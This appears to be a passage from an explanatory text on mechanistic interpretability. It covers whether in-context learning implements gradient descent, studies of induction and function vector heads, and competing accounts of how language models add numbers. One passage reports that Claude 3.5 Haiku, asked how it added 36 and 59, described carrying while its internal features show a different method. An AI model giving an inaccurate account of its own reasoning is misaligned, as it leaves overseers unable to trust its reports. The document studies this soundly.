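This is the formula for an attention head with query $x_q$, keys $x_i$ and values $y_i$, but without the softmax. The head does not need to compute $w$ explicitly. Attention that uses the match scores directly as weights is called linear attention.

In the construction, each example's position holds both $x_i$ and $y_i$, and the question's position holds $x_q$ and a 0. The query and key matrices keep only the $x$ part, the value matrix keeps only the $y$ part, and the output matrix multiplies by $-\eta/N$. The head therefore subtracts the updated inner model's prediction from each $y_i$, leaving the error. A second layer with the same matrices takes a second gradient step on those errors. The question's position accumulates the negative of the prediction, and the output layer reverses the sign.

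For example, if the data points are $(1,0)$ with $y=2$ and $(1,1)$ with $y=3$, the weights $(2,1)$ fit both, so the right answer for the question $(1,2)$ is 4. The question's match scores with the two data points are 1 and 3, so with $\eta=1$ the first layer predicts $\frac12(2\times1+3\times3)=5.5$. The remaining errors on the data points are −0.5 and −1, so the second layer adds $\frac12(-0.5\times1-1\times3)=-1.75$, which brings the prediction to 3.75.

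| Layers | Error left at (1, 0) | Error left at (1, 1) | Implied weights | Prediction for (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | (2.5, 1.5) | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | (1.75, 1) | 3.75 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.125 | (2, 1.125) | 4.25 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | (1.94, 1.06) | 4.06 |

From the second layer on, the construction requires each example to attend to later examples as well as earlier ones, but in language models a token can't attend to later tokens.

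Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single layer of linear attention on regression prompts with ten examples. After a correction for scale, its weight matrices matched the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. On inputs larger than any in training, the trained layer got worse in the same way as gradient descent. This is much more direct evidence that the layer implements gradient descent than a similar error curve would be, because the comparison covers the weights as well as the predictions. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps to shrink the errors faster.

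The match was worse with ordinary attention. Softmax weights are always positive, but the match scores in the formula can be negative, and one softmax head could not do as well as a gradient step. Two heads came closer. For a small score $s$, $e^s$ is about $1+s$, so subtracting the weight from a head with score $-s$ from the weight from a head with score $s$ leaves about $2s$, up to a common factor. With $s=0.1$, the difference is $1.105-0.905=0.2$. In a trained layer with two heads, the unwanted parts of the heads' weights nearly cancelled in this way.

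In real text, a question and its answer occupy different positions. When von Oswald and colleagues put the $x$ and $y$ values in alternating positions, a two-layer model first learned to combine information from neighbouring positions, and its loss then fell abruptly to the level reached by one step of gradient descent. This worked only when the first layer used a softmax. The previous-token head in the copying circuit similarly combines information from neighbouring positions.

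### What training converges to

A match between trained weights and a construction could be a coincidence of one setup. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that for one layer of linear attention and random regression prompts, the lowest possible training loss belongs to weights that take one gradient step. The step has a different size in each direction of the input. If the inputs have variance $\lambda_k$ in direction $k$ and each prompt has $n$ examples, the best step size in that direction is

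$$\frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}\lambda_k+\frac1n\sum_j\lambda_j}.$$

With two directions of variance 4 and 1, the step sizes are 0.249 and 0.994 for prompts with 1,000 examples, close to $1/\lambda_k$. For prompts with ten examples, they fall to 0.204 and 0.625 because fewer examples provide weaker evidence. The learned algorithm is thus adapted to the inputs and prompt lengths typical in training, unlike a general-purpose version of gradient descent.

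Training may not reach the lowest possible loss. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) proves that gradient descent does reach it for a single layer. For deeper models, Ahn and colleagues proved only that at some points where the gradient of the training loss is zero, each layer performs one step of gradient descent.

*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) extended the idea from regression to sequences of tokens, with ordinary softmax attention. Each token depends on one of the last few tokens. A fixed table gives the probability that one token leads to another, and the model can store this table in its weights. How often the relevant token is one step back, two steps back, or further varies between sequences, so the model has to learn these frequencies from the context.

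Suppose "b" comes one step after "a" and two steps after "c", and the table gives "b" a probability of 0.6 after "a" and 0.2 after "c". Then "a" gets 75% of the credit for "b", and "c" gets 25%. A three-layer transformer can average these credits for each distance over the whole sequence and put the averages through a softmax to get a weight for each distance. If the averages are 0.7 and 0.3 and the softmax multiplies them by 5, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. This calculation is one step of mirror descent, a method related to gradient descent for quantities that must add up to 1. Transformers trained from scratch on these sequences closely matched this construction in their predictions and attention patterns.

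### The objection from models trained on text

The researchers trained all these models on the same kind of task they tested them on. Garg and colleagues state that they used no actual text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that such results can't explain in-context learning in language models. Showing that some set of weights can run gradient descent on a prompt doesn't show that training on ordinary text produces those weights.

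Some of their arguments concern the weights. The construction by von Oswald and colleagues needs query and key matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, but the matrices in Meta's LLaMA-7B have far fewer entries near zero. In GPT-J, an older open model, the weights kept changing during a stretch of training when its ability to classify news from examples hardly changed. Neither argument is decisive. The construction depends only on the products of the matrices, and writing the same computation in different coordinates generally makes most of a matrix's zeros nonzero. Schiffman also found that different weights can carry out the same computation.

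The effect of example order is stronger evidence against equating in-context learning with gradient descent. A gradient step averages over the examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight news examples in ten different orders. Its predictions varied much more with the order than they did when it was trained on the examples, even with methods that process them one at a time. This rules out exact equivalence, but the model could still be running a rough version of gradient descent, which would also depend on order if earlier examples can't attend to later ones.

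Shen and colleagues also compared prompting with real gradient descent. They gave LLaMA-7B one to eight examples from four text classification datasets, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. In their main comparison, the ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between a prompted and a fine-tuned model than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies of 36% to 49%. Fine-tuning on 512 gave 65% to 75%, comparable to prompting with far fewer examples. Fine-tuning only the value matrix of one layer, where the construction locates the inner model, did not close the gap between fine-tuning and prompting.

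These results refute the idea that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the model on the prompt's examples. They are weaker evidence against a small inner model, because nobody knows which weights would contain it and the researchers could not try every subset of the weights. They also fine-tuned for 200 passes through the examples, whereas the construction takes one step per layer.

### A prompt as a change of weights

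Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, respond to this criticism by dropping the assumptions of linear attention and regression prompts. Their theorem covers any attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Let $a$ be the attention layer's output for the question alone, $a'$ its output when the prompt comes before the question, and $W$ the first matrix of the feed-forward layer. Then

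$$Wa'=(W+\Delta W)\,a,\qquad \Delta W=\frac{W(a'-a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}.$$

The pair of layers therefore gives the same output with the prompt as it would without the prompt but with different feed-forward weights. Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ gives $W(a'-a)$, because $a^{\top}a=\lVert a\rVert^2$, and adding $Wa$ gives $Wa'$. For example, if $W=2$, $a=3$ and $a'=5$ are single numbers, the output with the prompt is 10, and changing the weight to 10/3 gives the same output without the prompt.

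The theorem is correct, but it doesn't identify an algorithm, since any change in a matrix's input can be rewritten as a change in the matrix. Dherin and colleagues note that it also holds for recurrent networks. It would also hold for an untrained model, or for a head that attends only to irrelevant words. The change $\Delta W$ depends on the question too, so the same prompt gives different weights for each question, whereas real training produces one set of weights for all of them. Everything the model has extracted from the prompt is in the difference $a'-a$, which attention computes and the theorem takes as given.

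Dherin and colleagues also describe adding prompt tokens one at a time as a kind of gradient descent. If $\Delta_i$ is the matrix for step $i$, the loss they assign to that step is $\operatorname{trace}(\Delta_i^{\top}W)$, whose gradient is $\Delta_i$. Any sequence of weight changes can be described this way, even one that makes the predictions worse. In their experiment, a small transformer had nearly identical losses with the prompt and with the altered weights, as the algebra requires.

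### Which procedure language models use on hidden Markov sequences

To learn which procedure a model runs, researchers need to test it on tasks where different procedures give different answers, and to change its internal vectors. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) did both in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, using 12 open models trained on ordinary text, without fine-tuning. The models had 0.6 to 8 billion weights and came from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families.

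Each prompt was a sequence of symbols from a hidden Markov model with four states, and the language model had to predict the next symbol. Its only information about the underlying probabilities was the sequence itself. The researchers used 75 settings, covering every combination of five levels of randomness in how the states change, five levels of how reliably a state determines its symbol, and alphabets of two, four or eight symbols. For each setting, they generated 4,096 sequences and compared the language model's predictions after 4 to 4,096 symbols with those of several known predictors.

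| Predictor | Method |
|---|---|
| Ideal observer | Knows the true probabilities and updates its belief about the hidden state |
| Baum–Welch | Repeatedly re-estimates all the probabilities of the hidden Markov model |
| Spectral | Builds a rule for updating beliefs from counts of single symbols, pairs and triples |
| Linear n-gram | Adds up a learned contribution from each of the last $n$ symbols |
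| Non-linear n-gram | Learns a contribution for each combination of the last $n$ symbols |

With four symbols and $n=3$, the linear version has 12 possible inputs and the non-linear one has 64.

As the sequences got longer, the language models' predictions approached those of the ideal observer in most cases. No other predictor matched the language models in all settings and at all lengths. The researchers ruled out Baum–Welch because it did well on short sequences, where the language models improved only gradually. They proved that transformers can carry out the other three methods, which left the question of which one a trained model uses.

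In an easier version of the task, the researchers trained a transformer with one layer and one head on sequences from a single three-state process, so it could store the probabilities in its weights. It attended to a few recent symbols, and the map from its vectors to its predictions was almost identical to the best linear n-gram predictor for the last eight symbols.

The researchers used Qwen3-1.7B, a language model with 28 layers. They reduced each layer's vectors to the few directions with the most variation, then fitted linear probes for the quantities that each predictor would compute. They could recover the ideal observer's beliefs, which formed a noisy version of the fractal pattern known from small transformers.

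To test whether the model uses such quantities, they ran it on one sequence and replaced some or all of its vector at the last position with information from another sequence. If the model relies on that information, its prediction should change to suit the other sequence. In different versions of the test, they replaced the whole vector, replaced only its components along the main directions, or made the smallest change that would alter the probe's reading.

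The experiments compared two kinds of process. In one, the states change slowly and the symbols are noisy, so a good predictor has to combine evidence from many symbols. In the other, the latest symbol nearly reveals the state, so pair counts are almost enough to predict well. For both processes, all three replacements changed the predictions when made in later layers. With slow states and noisy symbols, the probe could already read the ideal beliefs in the first three layers, but replacing even the whole vector there did not change the predictions in this way. The final prediction therefore does not depend on that early copy of the beliefs. Later layers may collect the evidence again from earlier positions, which the replacement left untouched.

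Probes could also read pair counts in both cases, but changing the counts affected the predictions only when the latest symbol nearly revealed the state. In that case, changing them worked almost as well as changing the ideal beliefs. In OLMo-2-1B, which did poorly at the task, probes could read the ideal beliefs, but no replacement worked. Successful probes, including those of Akyürek and colleagues, are therefore weak evidence of what a model does.

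Of the predictors that must learn from the sequence, the n-gram family had the strongest effect overall. When the states changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, the model's accuracy matched the linear n-gram predictor's by the 64th symbol. Dai and colleagues conclude that language models learn from a limited window of recent symbols, in a way that resembles gradient descent, rather than carrying out ideal inference.

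The evidence supports the limited window better than it supports gradient descent. For the n-gram predictors, the researchers changed the predictor's score for each possible next symbol. This score is already close to the model's output, so changing it shows more about which predictions the model resembles than about how it computes them. An n-gram predictor can also learn its contributions by ridge regression, and the interventions don't distinguish this from gradient descent. Probes could partly read the learned contributions, but the study reports no test of whether the model uses them. It also analyzes only whole layers, so it doesn't identify which attention heads carry out the computation.

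### What induction heads contribute to few-shot learning

Symbols from a hidden Markov model have no meaning, so a language model has to learn everything about them from the prompt. Most few-shot prompts, by contrast, rely on knowledge the model already has. Given "France Paris, Japan Tokyo, Peru", a model has to recognise the task and already know that Peru's capital is Lima, because the examples don't contain that fact.

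Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning generally. Two research groups later found heads that seem instead to represent the task itself. The average output of such a head over many prompts for one task is part of a "function vector". Adding the function vector to the residual stream can make a model do the task without useful examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt, as in "France Tokyo, Japan Paris, Peru", so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over unshuffled prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

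The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score had no heads in common in seven models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But function vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function vector measure. Removing one kind of head can therefore also damage the other kind's function.

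To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function vector heads when they removed induction heads, and spared the top induction heads when they removed function vector heads. They tested each model on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function vector heads lowered it substantially. Without this separation, the two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model.

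The results differed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function vector heads did, though the gap shrank in larger models. Much of the apparent disagreement thus comes from using "in-context learning" to mean both predicting better from a longer text and doing a task from examples.

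The comparison slightly favours function vector heads because the researchers selected them for their effect on few-shot answers, though mostly on tasks that weren't in the test. They selected induction heads by where those heads attend in random text. This may exaggerate the difference, but it can't explain why removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

Induction heads might still matter earlier in training. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, and function vector heads after about 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept improving gradually. Many heads that ended up as function vector heads first had high induction scores, which later fell, and no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. Removing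 function vector heads with low induction scores still did considerable damage, which counts against another explanation they consider, that these heads do both jobs and only appear to change.

They proposed testing the first idea by suppressing induction heads during training. Şahin and colleagues ran a similar experiment, and their result counts against the idea because their model learned tasks such as naming capitals without strong induction heads. Weak induction heads might still be a necessary step, since the altered training did not remove them completely.

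## Whether large language models run procedures or collections of heuristics

The Dependence premise is that a trained model's predictions rely on the procedures it has learned. Addition is a good test case for language models trained on ordinary text, because the textbook procedure is well known and the training data contain it, both as explanations of carrying and as correctly worked sums. For 36 + 59, the school method adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Documents that show a method can influence a model's answers more than documents that contain the answers, but we can't infer from this which method the weights carry out.

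Many models can't directly apply the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying. Llama 3, for example, has a single token for every whole number below 1,000, so "36" enters the network as one vector rather than as a 3 and a 6. A model that never carries may still have an algorithm for adding, and researchers have described three quite different mechanisms.

### Many narrow rules in feed-forward neurons

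Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied two sizes of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. While a model processed a prompt such as "226 − 68 =", they replaced the output of one attention head or feed-forward layer with its output on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the prediction moved towards the other answer. Very few heads mattered, and each of those copied information from a single position, either a number or the operator, to the final position. Most feed-forward layers mattered, and in the 8-billion-weight Llama a linear probe could read the answer at the final position from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

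The researchers then looked at single neurons, the entries of the vector between a feed-forward layer's two matrices. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to get the right answers for a given operation. Many respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others depend on a single operand, such as one that is active when the first number is even.

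The combined support of weak rules like these can pick out one answer. Suppose one neuron supports results between 150 and 180, a second supports results between 140 and 165, and a third supports results that end in 8. Only 158, the right answer to 226 − 68, gets support from all three.

Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to types like these. Switching off every neuron of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that the type should affect, and by less on other problems. Switching off neurons from several types that applied to a particular problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of unrelated neurons. The researchers conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

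The rules also developed differently from the copying circuit. In Pythia-6.9B, they accumulated gradually from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint that was good at arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000. Nikankin and colleagues found no earlier mechanism that the rules had replaced. Gradual accumulation makes sense if each neuron lowers the loss a little on its own.

### Numbers as points on circles

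*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examined nearly the same models and reached a different conclusion. It tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama 3.1-8B got 98.0%.

In each model, the vector for a number $a$ is close to a fixed matrix times the list

$$\Bigl[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \dots\Bigr],\qquad T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100.$$

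Each pair of cosine and sine places the number on a circle, which it goes around once each time it increases by $T$. The first entry grows linearly with the number. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole pattern a generalised helix.

Numbers represented as points on a circle can be added by adding their angles, as small transformers trained on clock arithmetic do. The angles for 36 + 59 are as follows.

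| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The straight part of the helix separates 95 from 195.

To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran a model on one sum and replaced the vector of its first number with the fitted helix of a different number. This raised the score of the new sum by 7.21 on average. Using the new number's real vector instead raised it by 8.34, and using a standard summary of that vector with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13. Removing the helix did about as much damage as removing the whole vector. On three other tasks, including integer division and multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than the standard summary, so the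 vectors must contain other useful structure.

GPT-J has 448 attention heads, and 20 of them accounted for 84% of the effect of all heads on the answer. Eleven of these 20 mainly move the helices of the two numbers to the final position. Five, nearly all in late layers, pass the helix of the sum to the output, and four do some of both. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later feed-forward layers convert it into a score for each answer.

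The evidence is weakest at the step that would make this an algorithm. Adding angles requires products, as in

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta,$$

and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find this calculation in the model. They did find that a helix for $a+b$ describes the final position well. But any method that gets the sum right has to produce something that depends on $a+b$, so this shows the format of the result and not how the model computed it. The sum's helix also had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.

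The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that takes input from the circle with period 10 is active for numbers with a certain last digit, and Nikankin and colleagues would classify that neuron as a heuristic. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with periodic curves fitted to them, the model kept about 75% of its performance. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models represent numbers periodically, but consider this only part of the mechanism.

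### Two paths to 95

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They approximated the model's feed-forward layers with a second network whose units, called features, are easier to interpret, and mapped which features influence which. The map shows two parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path computes the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature that acts as one entry in an addition table, which activates "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

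No step carries a 1. The size estimate already includes the carry because it comes from the whole numbers, not just their tens digits. The estimate doesn't need to be accurate, since anything between 90 and 100 gives 95. But an estimate of 88 would give 85, which has the right last digit but the wrong tens digit.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1, but the features behind its answer were the same two paths as before. A model learns to predict explanations from text that explains sums and to predict results from text that contains sums, so it can learn to describe a procedure without learning to carry it out.

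The lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 is more general than a memorised sum. It was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. In a list of academic references, it helped the model predict the year of a journal's volume 36 by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, to get 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for the one that handles 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 supplied the 9 to be multiplied by 3.

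The role of attention is similar in all three accounts.

| Account | What attention does | Where the sum forms |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | A few heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position | About 200 neurons in each later feed-forward layer |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Heads bring in the two numbers, and a few late ones pass on the result | Mainly feed-forward layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J |
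| Anthropic, on Claude 3.5 Haiku | Brings properties of the numbers to the "=" sign | Features that stand in for feed-forward layers |

In these models, attention mostly retrieves the numbers and the feed-forward layers add them. This is evidence against the idea that attention carries all learned algorithms, though the Haiku study is weaker evidence on this point than the others because its method takes the attention patterns as given and can't show what determines where a head attends. The split is consistent with the finding that a warm-up's benefit for reversed addition depended on both attention and feed-forward layers.

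### Whether a sum of heuristics is an algorithm

A heuristic, as defined at the start, relies on a cue that only tends to accompany the right answer. Many of the rules in these models don't fit that definition. For example, if two numbers end in 6 and 9, their sum always ends in 5. That rule is exact but gives only part of the answer, and the school method also uses a memorised table of one-digit sums. The estimate "near 92" is closer to a heuristic, since it can be wrong, but combining it with the exact last digit gives the right answer whenever the estimate is close enough.

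A collection of partial rules can be an algorithm if it's right over the task's whole range and much shorter than a table of answers. Length is easier to judge than correctness. About 500,000 sums of two whole numbers have a result of at most 1,000, and 3,200 neurons cover them. That is far fewer rules than cases, but each neuron has thousands of weights, so it's much less clear that the rules take less storage than the table.

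How the number of rules grows is more informative than how many there are. If the largest result rises from 1,000 to 10,000, a table needs about 100 times as many entries. A set of rules that each cover a range of fixed width, such as 150 to 180, needs to be about ten times as large, and the school method needs no new rules. Range rules are therefore between a table and a general procedure. In Llama 3, this comparison applies only below 1,000, because numbers of 1,000 or more take more than one token and the model needs a further method to combine the tokens.

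GPT-J gets a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, so it fails the requirement of being right over the whole range. Its errors alone don't show that it lacks an algorithm, since a noisy network could carry out a correct method unreliably. The kind of error is more informative. When Llama 3 8B adds several numbers, its wrong answers tend to share most digits with the right answer but needn't be close to it in value. A single noisy estimate of size would produce the opposite pattern, so the model probably handles digits at least partly separately. Nikankin and colleagues found that failed problems had more relevant neurons than solved ones, but that these neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in total. Either a set of heuristics or a noisy algorithm could produce this result.

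Two experiments could separate the possibilities better. One would train a language model on text that omits a block of sums, such as every sum of a number in the thirties and a number in the fifties. A model that adds angles should still get these sums right, while a model that relies on neurons tuned to particular combinations of numbers should get them wrong. The other would move one number's vector one step around every circle and check whether the answer rises by one, whatever the second number is. Kantamneni and Tegmark came close to this when they replaced one number's helix, but they report averages over 100 pairs of prompts, which can hide regions where the method fails.

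Transformers can learn exact addition. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small transformer, trained on addition, whose whole procedure for adding long numbers the researchers could verify. They then placed it inside a larger untrained model and trained the combined model to subtract as well, and it reused much of the addition circuit. Since the architecture allows exact addition, the untidy way language models add more likely comes from training on text where sums are a tiny part of what the model has to predict.

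### One set of circles for sums, days and months

Work from 2026 suggests that Llama 3.1-8B uses the circles for more than addition. *Algorithms in a real LLM* (Yudin, 2026) repeats and extends experiments on this model from *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a paper by the company Goodfire. According to Yudin, Goodfire trained probes only on addition to read a number's position on six circles, with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, from the model's vectors at layer 18. The probes also worked on questions such as which day comes six days after Sunday.

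Changing the vectors along the probes' directions to encode a different result often changed the answer to match. When Yudin repeated the experiment, the model gave the new answer 60% of the time for sums (chance was 4%), 55% for weekdays (chance was 14%), and 65% for months. This is stronger evidence than a successful probe alone, because a probe can read information that the model doesn't use, as the hidden Markov study showed. The result also makes it unlikely that the model uses a separate table for each task.

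Removing all twelve of the probes' directions at layer 18 lowered accuracy only from 92% to 86% on sums and from 69% to 67% on weekdays, so the circles are not the whole mechanism. Yudin then twice trained new probes on what remained and found the same circles each time. The model seems to store several copies of the information, and perhaps stores it in other forms too.

However, the measurements do not fit together well. With newly trained probes, removing twelve directions at layer 18 lowered weekday accuracy to about 25%, a much larger drop than before. Removing such directions from eight layers at once left it at 29%, so removing more did slightly less harm. Yudin doesn't explain these differences. Until someone does, the experiments are better evidence that shared circles exist than of how much the model depends on them. The experiments also examine the vectors after whole layers, and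 don't identify the heads or neurons that produce them.

Yudin also asked Llama to divide in clock arithmetic, which a small transformer can master if trained only on that task. Llama was right 100% of the time with a 3-hour clock, 56% with a 5-hour clock, and 3% with a 97-hour clock. The result fits the view that ordinary text determines which procedures a model learns, since people often write about sums and dates but rarely about division on a 97-hour clock.

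### How far n-gram rules go

In 2024, Timothy Nguyen tested how well simple rules can describe a transformer's predictions on ordinary prose. Each rule predicts the next token from counts in the training data, using some of the last few tokens. After "the cat sat on the", one rule might look up what usually follows "on the", and another what usually appears three tokens after "sat". The transformer's most probable token matched that of the best-fitting rule at 79% of positions in simple children's stories and 68% in Wikipedia.

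These figures describe the predictions but don't explain them. Nguyen selected the best rule for each position by comparing the rules with the transformer's own output, so the rules leave out how a model would choose which one to apply. Much of the computation may go into that choice. The comparison also doesn't show that the transformer stores such counts.

An induction head can complete an invented surname that appeared earlier in the text, which counts from the training data cannot do. Such cases are a small share of all tokens, so a collection of n-gram rules can match most of a model's predictions and still miss the procedures that distinguish the model from a lookup table.

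### The limits of reverse-engineering

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict emotional situations, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar failures in research on neural networks. Several common methods, including some that intervene on the network, have given plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

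The studies of addition partly meet this standard. Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that a helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no effect on the answer, and Nikankin and colleagues compared their chosen neurons with random ones. But neither study tested its explanation directly against the other's. One could replace the activity of the same neurons first with periodic curves and then with the labelled rules, and see which gets more sums right. Nikankin and colleagues reported that their circuit kept 96% of the model's performance, but its parts still had their real activity, so the figure shows which parts matter, not whether the rules describe them correctly.

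The detailed results also come from favourable conditions. The prompts were short, most of the numbers fitted into one token, and the researchers often analysed only problems that the model solved. GPT-J, the model that has been explained most completely, dates from 2021. Reports from that period and shortly after that language models fail at long multiplication or long chains of reasoning are now out of date. They were never good evidence about mechanisms, because a model can score poorly while running a noisy algorithm or score well by using good heuristics.

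Newer models make the task harder. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but this has proven difficult. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's shift towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because models now do more of their reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A Google DeepMind team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that the gap between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

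A model would be hard to describe completely whether it contained many redundant copies of a clean procedure or thousands of unrelated rules, so these changes of plan are not evidence that large models lack algorithms.

Some researchers are more optimistic about the tools. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that earlier researchers were wrong to think that neurons mix unrelated concepts. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job and that only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if it holds, a list of what each neuron does would not settle whether models run procedures or collections of heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues had already labelled 91% of the important neurons for arithmetic, but researchers still dispute how those neurons work together.
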